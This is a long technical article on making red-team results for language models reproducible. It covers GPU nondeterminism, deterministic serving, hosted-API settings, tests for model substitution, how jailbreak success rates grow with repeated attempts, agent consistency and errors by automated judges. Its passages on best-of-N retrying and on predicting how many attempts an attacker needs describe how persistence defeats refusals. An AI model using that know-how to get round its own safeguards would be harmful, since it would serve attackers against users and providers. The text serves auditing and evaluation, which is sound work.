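### How other users' traffic changes a response

Computers store these scores as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of significant digits. Every addition rounds its result, so the total depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000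 times, added them up each time, and got 102 different totals.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, usually on a graphics processor (GPU) with many cores working in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that differences between runs are not mainly caused by cores finishing at unpredictable times and changing the order of addition, although this is a common explanation. When a model generates text, the small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, normally combine the cores' results in a fixed order. One matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result every time.

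The order in which a server adds numbers can change with other users' traffic, and so can the response a tester gets. The server processes many requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers alone. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits a single sum among several cores and then adds the parts. A system is batch-invariant if a request's output does not depend on the other requests in its batch, and most hosted models lack this property.

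A model's scores can also depend on how the server divides a conversation. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare a model reading 100 tokens and then generating 50 with a model reading all 150 at once. The kernels group the numbers differently in the two cases, so an auditor who pastes a logged conversation into a single prompt may get slightly different scores from those that produced the original replies.

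### One question asked a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at a temperature of zero. It received 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". The other differences appeared later in the text.

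The company then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. The change made the server slower: in a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after the engineers improved one kernel.

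The 80 versions show that sampling is not the only source of variation. Because the experiment used a single harmless prompt, they can't be used to estimate how often a refusal would change.

### The falling cost of deterministic serving

Other engineers soon built on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models. In tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same input, while the deterministic mode always produced just one. The deterministic mode caused an average slowdown of about 34 percent.

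LMSYS also made random sampling repeatable in its SGLang software. For each possible next token, SGLang computes a random amount from the request's own seed, adds it to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The same input and seed then give the same response even at a temperature above zero. But Xin and colleagues later found that seeded responses changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used a different sampling method. The responses stayed the same when every request used ordinary temperature sampling. An auditor should ask whether the laboratory tested its deterministic mode with mixed sampling methods in the same batch.

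A deterministic mode can also slow down users who do not need it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests at once on SGLang, which generated 931 tokens per second in ordinary mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable output, the whole batch had to use slower kernels and speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates tokens as usual and then checks them in blocks of a fixed size, so the check always adds numbers in the same order and arrives at the same tokens. If a token fails the check, the server discards everything after the last match and continues from there. With one repeatable request in 11, this method reached 911 tokens per second.

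*Detent*, from November 2026, keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes only the few values that let the batch affect which kernel runs. On two models, Xin and colleagues found that this took 4 to 17 percent more time per token than standard settings. The deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another common serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as standard settings.

Cost is therefore a weak reason for a developer to claim that a dedicated test server cannot produce repeatable outputs. Portability is a bigger obstacle, because *Detent* guarantees matching outputs only within one deployment, with the same model, software version, hardware arrangement and fixed values. An auditor with different GPUs cannot expect to reproduce a developer's log word for word.

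### Why borderline refusals are the least repeatable

Rounding errors matter most when the leading candidates for the next token have nearly equal probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured how much these errors change the probabilities of individual tokens. The researchers ran four open models on four types of GPU, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei. They ran each of ten general-knowledge questions alongside others in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and repeated every configuration 50 times. They compared token probabilities only up to the point where the texts diverged.

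Across the 50 runs, about 90 percent of the probabilities for the ten most likely tokens at each step varied by less than 0.01 percent, and roughly 1 percent varied by as much as 5 percent. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and largest for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. The pattern was nearly the same for every model and GPU. Larger batches increased the variation, but model size made little difference across the range tested, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

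The explanation lies in the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The scores themselves varied by similar amounts everywhere. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores z₁ and z₂, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

and a small change δ in the difference between the scores changes p by about p(1 − p)δ. That product is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero at both ends.

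Suppose an assistant's first token decides whether it refuses a request. The table shows how much a score change of 0.04 would shift the probability of refusal, p. It also shows how often two runs with different seeds would disagree, which is 2p(1 − p).

| Probability of refusal | Shift from a score change of 0.04 | Chance that two fresh runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.04 points | 2% |
| 90% | 0.36 points | 18% |
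| 80% | 0.64 points | 32% |
| 50% | 1.00 point | 50% |

At a temperature of zero, a shift of one percentage point matters only if the two tokens are almost tied. It can lower the probability of a refusal token from 50.4 to 49.4 percent, so that the assistant complies, but it can't change the outcome when that probability is 80 percent. At a higher temperature with a fixed seed, a one-point shift changes the chosen token in about one replay in a hundred. With fresh seeds, ordinary sampling causes far more disagreement between replays than rounding does. In all three situations, refusals that were nearly compliances are the hardest to repeat.

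Fu and colleagues did not use attack prompts, but Larsen's study of harmful requests, described earlier, fits the same pattern. For each of the four models he tested, the requests that drew more compliance also had less stable labels. Even at a temperature of zero, where the seed has no effect, 5 to 12 percent of requests received different labels over five runs.

The wording of the responses varied much more than their labels. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to 73.4 percent of the requests. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6 percent, yet its labels changed on just 9.2 percent. For nine Qwen requests, all five responses were identical but the AI judge's labels differed. An auditor who reruns an attack therefore has to rerun or recheck the judge too, and should not treat different wording as a failed reproduction.

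A single run can give some warning of instability. Fu and colleagues suggest estimating instability from the token probabilities, so an auditor who can see those probabilities could look for near-ties at the words where a refusal begins.

### What a hosted service lets a tester control

A laboratory with its own copy of a model can choose the kernels, the software version and the batch. Customers of a hosted service can set only what the provider exposes, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a seed usually cannot remove the effects of batching on such a service. They add that repeating an agent's run also requires recorded tool outputs and the exact text that the agent assembled for the model.

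According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's 2024 documentation described a seed setting but promised only "mostly consistent" outputs. OpenAI also returned a "system fingerprint", a code that helps users notice changes to the system behind the model. An auditor who sees different fingerprints on two runs knows that the system may have changed between them. Even if the fingerprints match, the text may not, because the batch can still differ.

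Providers can add or remove these controls with each new model, so an auditor has to check, for the exact model and test date, whether the service accepts a seed and a temperature, lets customers request a fixed version, and identifies its backend.

A service may also accept a setting and ignore it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, examined two open models that many companies offer through the marketplace OpenRouter. Of the 36 endpoints, or access points, that the researchers could classify, 10 did at least one of three things: run the model at very low numerical precision, document adding their own standing instructions, or ignore the requested temperature. Ordinary hosts also differ in undocumented ways. For example, one model's own developer applied a penalty that makes the model less likely to reuse words. These differences aren't necessarily dishonest, but a jailbreak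 that works in 5 percent of attempts at one host may work more or less often at another.

Providers can also replace a model without changing its name. Joshi and colleagues list such silent updates among the reasons identical requests give different results over time. Requesting a dated version, where the provider offers one, reduces this risk, but the provider may still change the hardware, the serving software or a separate safety filter.

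### Testing whether an endpoint still serves the same model

If a jailbreak stops working, the auditor needs to know whether the model has changed or the new runs failed by chance. Several statistical tests check whether the model has changed, using only the text that an endpoint returns.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one response from the endpoint with many from a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor scores all the responses and finds the percentile of the endpoint's response. If the endpoint runs the same model, every percentile is equally likely. Clustered percentiles suggest a different model. The method avoids specially constructed prompts because a dishonest host could recognise them and send only those to the genuine model.

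Differences in settings between honest hosts also shift the percentiles. When *API-TAIL* adjusted the rank test to tolerate these differences, the test never detected a host that answered 10 percent of 200 requests with another model. The paper's own method measures how improbable each response is under the claimed model. It then finds the single temperature that best fits the whole set of responses, which accounts for most of the effect of unusual settings, and counts the responses that remain very improbable. The endpoint fails if that count exceeds what 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would normally produce.

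With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in fees, this method had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent substitution in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each honest endpoint at most 6.9 percent of the time. The method performed worst in the case most relevant to silent updates, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, taken from the developer's own platform, and the tester used default settings. In that case, it had no measurable chance of detecting a 10 percent substitution and a 7 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent substitution. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used on most closed models.

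*KBF* (2026) describes a way to detect model substitution without access to the weights. The method prompts an endpoint for numerical facts at the limit of a reference model's knowledge and checks whether it recalls the same ones. It detected all 155 substitutions tested, with no false alarms. Of 28 reseller endpoints, 7 did not match the advertised model.

An auditor could record a model's answers to such factual questions on the day of a red-team test and ask the questions again before relying on the test result. Matching answers would make it unlikely that the model had been completely replaced. Its safety training could still have changed, because an update could make a model refuse more or fewer requests without changing the facts it knows. Rerunning a sample of the original attacks tests for that change more directly.

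### Exact replay and statistical reproduction

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means every run gives exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means the frequencies of different outputs stay the same, and semantic stability means their meaning stays the same. Bitwise determinism corresponds to exact replay of a red-team log. An auditor who wants distributional reproducibility can use statistical reproduction, which requires the finding to recur in at least m of n fresh runs, or the success rate to match within a stated tolerance.

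Suppose a log shows that a jailbreak worked in 30 of 100 runs. The auditor decides in advance to make 20 fresh runs and to accept the finding if at least 3 succeed. The finding has a 96 percent chance of passing if the true success rate is 30 percent, and a 7.5 percent chance if the true rate is 5 percent.

Confirming the 30 percent rate itself takes more runs. Requiring the second result to fall inside the first result's 95 percent confidence interval is a common mistake, because both results contain sampling error. A second test of the same size falls outside that interval about one time in six even if nothing has changed.

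If the tolerance is 10 points, the 90 percent interval for the difference between the two rates should lie entirely between −10 and +10 points. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because two small tests will rarely differ significantly. With 100 runs in each test and rates near 30 percent, the interval extends about 10.7 points either side of the observed difference, so even identical results would fail. With 400 runs in each, it extends 5.3 points, so the rates agree within the tolerance if the observed difference is no more than 4.7 points.

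Rates over a long list of prompts can be stable even when individual answers are not. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked several models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3 8B gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 25 percent of the questions. Its accuracy across all questions averaged 52.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between repetitions. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 96 percent of questions.

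Xin and colleagues found the same contrast when only the server load changed. Across three load levels, Qwen3-30B gave different text on 790 of 1,319 mathematics problems and different final answers on 33, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 percent. A red team can expect similar stability in a single rate reported over many attacks, but not in the result of one particular jailbreak, because there are no other results to average it with.

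### Which one an audit should require

Exact replay is most valuable for a rare and serious failure. If an assistant gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 runs, an auditor needs about 30,000 fresh runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen again. A deterministic server with the logged seed can reproduce the failure in one run. The replay also shows that the logged response came from that model under those settings, which a developer might otherwise dispute. Gond and colleagues list safety audits among the tasks that need this degree of repeatability.

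An exact replay doesn't show how often a model gives a particular response. A thousand replays of the same prompt with the same seed produce the same response every time, so they amount to a single trial. A developer could truthfully report 1,000 refusals in 1,000 runs after sampling only one response.

Joshi and colleagues object that deterministic testing hides failures. A model that refuses a harmful request 95 percent of the time at normal settings will always refuse it at temperature zero, if refusal is its most likely response, but users at normal settings will get a harmful answer once in 20 attempts. The study of rare harmful outputs discussed earlier strongly supports this argument, because repeated sampling from Llama 3.1 8B produced harmful answers to most of the requests that had seemed safe when judged only by the model's most likely response.

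The objection is decisive against testing only at a temperature of zero, but it is much weaker against deterministic serving, which does not require that setting. A server with batch-invariant kernels can sample at the temperature that users get, with a different seed for each run. Xin and colleagues generated 512 responses this way at a temperature of 1 on each of three models, and every response replayed exactly when the batch changed. A red team could do the same with its attacks. The results over many seeds would give the success rate, and any single response could still be replayed exactly.

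The deterministic test server may use different kernels from the public service, so its results may not apply there. On the mathematics problems, *Detent* was about as accurate as the standard software, which suggests that the change in rounding has little effect on average rates. This may not hold for attacks near the borderline, and checking would require running some of them on both systems.

A regulator with access to the developer's servers can therefore reasonably require an exact replay of each serious failure in the log and fresh runs at normal settings for any stated rate. An outside auditor of a hosted model can usually obtain only the fresh runs. That auditor should set m, n and the tolerance before the first run, and check the endpoint's identity before and after the test.

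## Experiments on how success rates change with settings and attempts

An auditor who reruns attacks on a hosted model must choose the settings and the number of attempts per prompt. Increasing the number of attempts can by itself raise the attack success rate of an unchanged system from 20 percent to nearly 100 percent.

### Two systems with the same one-shot rate

Suppose two assistants each have a one-shot rate of 20 percent on the same list of attack prompts. A fifth of the prompts work every time against the first, the concentrated assistant, and the rest never work. Every prompt works a fifth of the time against the second, the even assistant.

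A tester now sends each prompt 50 times and counts the prompts that work at least once. The concentrated assistant's rate stays at 20 percent because the other 80 percent of prompts never work. Against the even assistant, all 50 attempts at a prompt fail with probability 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000, so nearly 100 percent of prompts work at least once.

Most real systems fall between these two. The middle row of the table assumes that the prompts' success rates follow a beta distribution, in which a third of the prompts work less than 5 percent of the time and about 12 percent work more than half the time.

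| Success rates of the prompts | One-shot | Within 5 attempts | Within 50 attempts | All 5 attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth always work, the rest never | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Mixed | 20% | 49% | 82% | 2% |
| Every prompt works a fifth of the time | 20% | 67% | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

If the one-shot rate is r, the rate within k attempts must lie between r and 1 − (1 − r)^k. With a one-shot rate of 20 percent and 50 attempts, that range is 20 percent to nearly 100 percent, so a regulator can infer very little from the one-shot rate about how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed.

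### Forty-nine responses at each of 49 settings

Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in an experiment on two older models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. They retested a claim by Huang and colleagues (2023) that some decoding settings make a model much easier to attack. Huang's team had sampled a few responses at each of 49 settings and pooled them, which mixed the effect of the settings with the effect of making many attempts.

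To separate the two, the researchers sampled 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful prompts at each of the 49 settings, or 240,100 responses per model. The settings varied the temperature and the number of candidate tokens the decoder could choose from. The researchers also added temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, since the original study had stopped at 1.0.

On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-shot success rate stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, while the success rate within 49 attempts climbed steadily as the temperature rose. The smaller model's one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so temperature had some effect there even without repeated attempts.

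The rates for individual prompts explain the difference. A higher temperature made many prompts less likely to work, but it raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one. A prompt whose success rate rises from 0 to 2 percent barely changes the average, but it now has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 49 attempts. The higher temperature made the model less like the concentrated assistant and more like the even one.

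Chouldechova's team then re-examined a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, who had tried each method about 50 times per prompt but sent the plain, undisguised prompts only once. When Chouldechova's team sent the 160 plain prompts to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, 83 percent of them succeeded at least once. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88 percent on Llama 2, and most of the others were below 60 percent. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different judges, but they still give good reason to doubt that a jailbreak adds much unless it beats resending the plain prompt the same number of times.

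The 83 percent is a poor measure of danger, however, because many of the 160 prompts ask for nothing harmful. One asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. The researchers judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. The percentages are also weak evidence about current models, which have had different safety training.

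### When two rates measure the same thing

A measured success rate estimates a probability, such as the chance that a new prompt of the same kind works within 50 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two rates is meaningful only if the probabilities behind them are comparable. They compare this to medicine, where nobody would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate is higher than the standard treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part. Confidence intervals cannot make such a comparison valid, because they show only how precisely each study measured its own quantity.

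To define a success rate, a tester has to state what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the prompts represent, what the attacker can do, how the system is configured, and how single attempts combine into a result for each request. Researchers have used the name "Top-1" for two different combining rules. Suppose one jailbreak template works on half of the requests and another works on the other half. The rate is 100 percent if a request counts when either template works, but 50 percent if the tester reports the better of the two templates.

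It also matters whether the tester chose the template using the same requests used to calculate the reported rate. A template that did best on those requests will usually do worse on new ones.

Comparisons between kinds of harm have the same problem. A higher success rate for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content prompts were milder. The comparison is sound if each set of prompts is a fair sample of what users send in that category and the measurements are accurate. A judge that errs more often on one set of answers can create a difference where none exists.

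### Predicting success over many attempts

An auditor can calculate the rate within k attempts from any log that has at least k responses to each prompt. If c of the n responses to a prompt were successes, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 successes in 10 responses, the estimate for 5 attempts is 1 − 21/252, or 92 percent. The auditor then averages the estimates over all the prompts.

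This formula cannot go beyond the number of responses in the log, and a determined attacker may make thousands of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the rate within 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per prompt. They fit a beta distribution to the prompts' success rates, as in the beta-binomial model described earlier. Its parameter α is small when many prompts have success rates very close to zero. Over a large number of attempts N, the share of prompts that have not yet worked shrinks in proportion to N^−α. If S_n is the measured rate within n attempts, the prediction is

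S_N ≈ 1 − (1 − S_n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 70 percent of prompts worked within 100 attempts. The predicted rate within 1,000 attempts is 85 percent if α is 0.3 and 92.5 percent if α is 0.6. Two systems with the same success rate after 100 attempts can therefore have different rates later, and the number of successes for each prompt gives some indication of whether they will.

The researchers tested this on 159 requests from HarmBench, with three automated attack methods, two target models and two judges. Across the 12 combinations, the predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler calculation that treated each prompt's observed success rate as its true rate was off by 12.0 points. Its predictions were never too high, because it assumes that a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed.

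The ranking of attack methods also changed with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a method that randomly changes the text had a lower one-shot success rate than a trained attack model, but a higher success rate by the 15th attempt. Within 1,000 attempts, it succeeded on 92.6 percent of requests, compared with 75.2 percent for the trained model. A developer who used one-shot rates to decide which attack to defend against first would have chosen the trained model, even though random changes worked more often for a persistent attacker.

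Feng and colleagues also inverted the formula to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. Using data from 200 attempts per request, they predicted that succeeding on 95 percent of requests would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The method can overestimate success rates for well-defended systems. A beta distribution assumes that every prompt can eventually work, so the predicted rate always approaches 100 percent with more attempts. If a fifth of the prompts can never work, the real rate levels off at 80 percent while the predicted rate keeps rising. A fitted α also applies only to one combination of attack, target, judge and prompt set. The newest model in the experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, dates from April 2025, so an auditor would have to fit the curve again for a current model.

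### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Larsen's study of harmful requests also separates the effects of seed and temperature. The table gives the share of requests whose label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) changed at least once across five seeds at a fixed temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 12.0% |
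| 0.3 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 20.1% | 17.2% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 22.8% | 23.6% | 18.4% |

Although labels changed more often at higher temperatures, full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1.0. Larsen suggests that some responses at that setting were too incoherent to help with the request.

The scoring rule changed the result about as much as the temperature did. With three labels, an average of 24.9 percent of requests across the models did not get the same label in all 20 runs. This fell to 17.8 percent when Larsen counted partial compliance as a successful attack, and to 11.4 percent when he counted it as a refusal.

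For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label across five seeds 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.0. Larsen recommends at least three responses per request, and more at higher temperatures. This is reasonable advice for finding out what a model usually does, but the majority label is the wrong measure of risk from a persistent attacker, because a request that draws four refusals and one harmful answer is labeled a refusal.

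He also looked at how many attempts an attacker would need. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, the model fully complied at least once in 20 runs. Among these, the median number of attempts to the first full compliance was 2, and 69 percent needed no more than 5. Twenty runs would seldom detect a request that succeeds once in several hundred attempts, so these figures leave out most such requests.

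### Counting only attacks that work repeatedly

Some researchers consider one success in many attempts too easy a standard and count only attacks that succeed every time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, count a jailbreak as successful only if a judge model returns a verdict of "harmful" on all k checks. They tested four automated attack methods on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two sizes of Meta's Llama Guard as the judge.

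Going from one check to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations. One method's rate fell from 96 to 80 percent. The researchers present this as evidence that lucky draws inflate published success rates and that many jailbreaks do not work consistently.

In their control experiment, the drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, and ten checks gave the same rate as one. The drop therefore came from random variation in the judge's verdicts and is not evidence that the target models resisted the attack on later attempts. An auditor should not use the drop of 12 to 24 points to lower a developer's reported rate unless the developer used a similarly random judge.

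The exact figures also need to be read with care because the paper is inconsistent. It describes an evaluation set of 10 prompts in its results but 1,000 in its appendix. If the set had only 10, one changed result would move the success rate by 10 points. The introduction also states that a higher judge temperature inflates success rates by up to 54 points, while the results show a fall of 54 points, from 86 to 32 percent, with ten checks.

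Other settings had less regular effects. Changing the target model's temperature during evaluation moved the rate by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction. Changing the attack's seed moved it by up to 20 points in most configurations and by 50 in one. The attack methods ranked in the same order throughout. Monteuuis and colleagues ask researchers to publish the number of checks and the judge's temperature with every success rate, which takes almost no effort and would let readers detect the problem.

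### How consistently agents behave

An agent takes many steps, so small differences between runs have more chances to change the result. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a measure called pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. For a safety rule, pass^k is one minus the chance that at least one of k attempts breaks the rule. An agent that follows a rule in 99 percent of independent runs has a 37 percent chance of following it in all of 100 runs.

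The most recent large comparison covers ordinary tasks and not attacks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers define outcome consistency as the average over all tasks of

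(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04.

Outcome consistency helps to distinguish a system that fails mostly on certain tasks from one whose failures are spread evenly. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5 percent on the airline tasks and an outcome consistency of 0.829. If every task had had the same 79.5 percent chance of success, the expected consistency over five runs would have been about 0.48. Most of the failures were therefore concentrated on certain tasks.

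GPT-5.5 was less consistent on open-ended work. Princeton's *Agent* page for the model gives a broader consistency score, which also covers its actions and resource use. The score was 0.84 on the airline tasks but 0.61 on the GAIA tasks, where accuracy was 62.8 percent.

Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency remained low across all 15 models and that newer models did not reliably improve it on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. An auditor who reruns an attack on an agent should therefore check for the same forbidden outcome rather than expect the same sequence of steps.

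Several models also did markedly worse on GAIA when the researchers rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, although most handled simulated software failures well. A red team that tries only one wording of each request could therefore miss a weakness.

These scores may make the agents look better than they are, because the researchers set the temperature to zero for models that supported it, which removes most of the variation that users would see. Hosted services still show some variation at that setting. When Monteuuis and colleagues repeated 20 harmless questions at temperature zero, the answers matched exactly 98.5 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

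### Which rate supports which claim

The one-shot rate estimates how often a single response goes wrong. It is the right measure for a claim about typical use if the tester uses the deployed settings and draws the prompts from real use. A one-shot rate on a list of jailbreaks doesn't estimate how often typical use goes wrong, because ordinary users rarely send jailbreaks.

To support a claim about a persistent attacker, the tester needs the rate of success within k attempts. The tester should choose k based on how many attempts such an attacker could make, given prices, usage limits and how quickly the provider closes suspicious accounts. It is better to report rates for several values of k than for one, because the ranking of attacks or systems can reverse as k grows. The tester also has to say whether an attempt means a new response to the same prompt or a newly worded prompt.

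A claim that a new version is safer needs the same kind of success rate for both versions, measured with the same prompts, settings, number of attempts and judge. Even then, one kind of rate may not be enough. Suppose a fifth of prompts always worked against the old version and the rest never did, while every prompt works 5 percent of the time against the new one. The success rate for a single attempt has fallen from 20 to 5 percent, but the share of prompts that work at least once in 50 attempts has risen from 20 to 92 percent. A developer could truthfully report the first change as an improvement, even though the new version is much more vulnerable to anyone willing to retry.

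Running each prompt repeatedly can reveal both changes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* compares two settings using two statistical tests, which also suit comparisons between two versions of a model. It applies McNemar's test, the paired comparison described earlier, to whether a task succeeds on every run. It uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the number of successes on each task, so this test can also detect partial improvements.

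*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar approach for certifying agents. Testers would set the minimum acceptable results before starting, then run tasks repeatedly, with more runs where results vary or mistakes are serious. They would keep the measures separate instead of combining them into one score. Red-team results would then have one limit on the one-shot rate and another on the rate within k attempts. The new version in the example would exceed the second limit even if it stayed within the first.

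## Experiments on errors by automated judges

A red team that runs thousands of trials usually uses a language model to judge which attacks succeeded, so the measured attack success rate depends on the judge's errors as well as on the system under test.

### How judge errors change a measured rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If θ is the true success rate, the judge flags a share TPR of the successful attacks and a share FPR of the rest, so on average

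measured rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Suppose 1 percent of attacks succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90 percent and a false positive rate (FPR) of 2 percent. In 10,000 trials, the judge flags 90 of the 100 successful attacks and 198 of the 9,900 failed ones. The measured success rate is 2.9 percent, almost three times the true rate. Only 31 percent of the flagged responses come from successful attacks, a share known as the judge's precision.

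Such a judge could easily cause a safe system to fail an audit. Under the guarded rule described earlier, a system passes a test of 300 attacks if no more than 8 succeed. A system with a true attack success rate of 1 percent would almost always pass with a perfect judge, but only about half the time with this one, because it adds about six false successes.

The judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true success rate θ equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), here 16.7 percent. Above that, the judge understates the rate. Because the error depends on the true rate, a single margin of error for a judge can mislead. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of long jailbreak conversations, reports that its judge has an FPR of about 12 percent and misses about 15 percent of successes, for a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. By the formula, that margin is right only for true rates between about 35 and 54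 percent. At a true rate of 10 percent, the judge would report 19 percent.

Missed successes also weaken a clean result. If a judge finds no successes in 520 attacks, the upper bound on the true success rate is 0.57 percent if the judge is perfect, and 0.75 percent if it misses 24 percent of successes.

### Equally safe systems with different scores

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46 and 60 percent. Those figures imply the following error rates:

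| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

A customer comparing the two would choose system A because of a 14-point difference that comes entirely from the judge.

Automated judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova's team cites an earlier study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made this error with other models. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) tests an attack that draws long, scholarly answers. Model judges put the attack's success rate 25 percentage points higher than human judges did for GPT-5, and 15 points higher for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

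Comparisons between attack methods have the same weakness. Some attacks add strings of nonsense characters to a prompt, and a judge can misclassify the garbled responses that result. Huang's team, whose work on decoding settings was discussed earlier, found that its judge flagged responses containing only special markers, and had to filter them out.

### Judges compared with human labels

In Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, four judges scored the same 596 responses, each of which already had labels from three people. One judge was a classifier trained for the task by the makers of HarmBench. The other three were small general-purpose models with a short instruction to say whether the response complied. By majority vote, the people counted about 45 percent of the responses as successful attacks. The published results imply these rates for the judges:

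| Judge | TPR | FPR | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | under 1% | 3% |

A developer could report 53 percent or 3 percent from the same responses. The gap is probably smaller with stronger judges, since these models have at most 13 billion parameters and Gao did not tune the instruction. The classifier also had an advantage because HarmBench's makers built this dataset to validate it.

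Changing the judge also changes the results of a widely used testing tool. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) used Garak, an open-source program that attacks models automatically, to collect about 23,000 responses from three models. It scored each response twice, once with Garak's own judges, most of which search for fixed phrases, and once with the model Grok 4.1. The two verdicts differed on more than 5 percent of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. When another model's verdicts were used as the standard, Garak's judges were right 72 percent of the time and Grok 89 percent, although Garak's judges did better in four categories. That standard is imperfect, since the model agreed with one of the researchers on 93 percent of 200 responses.

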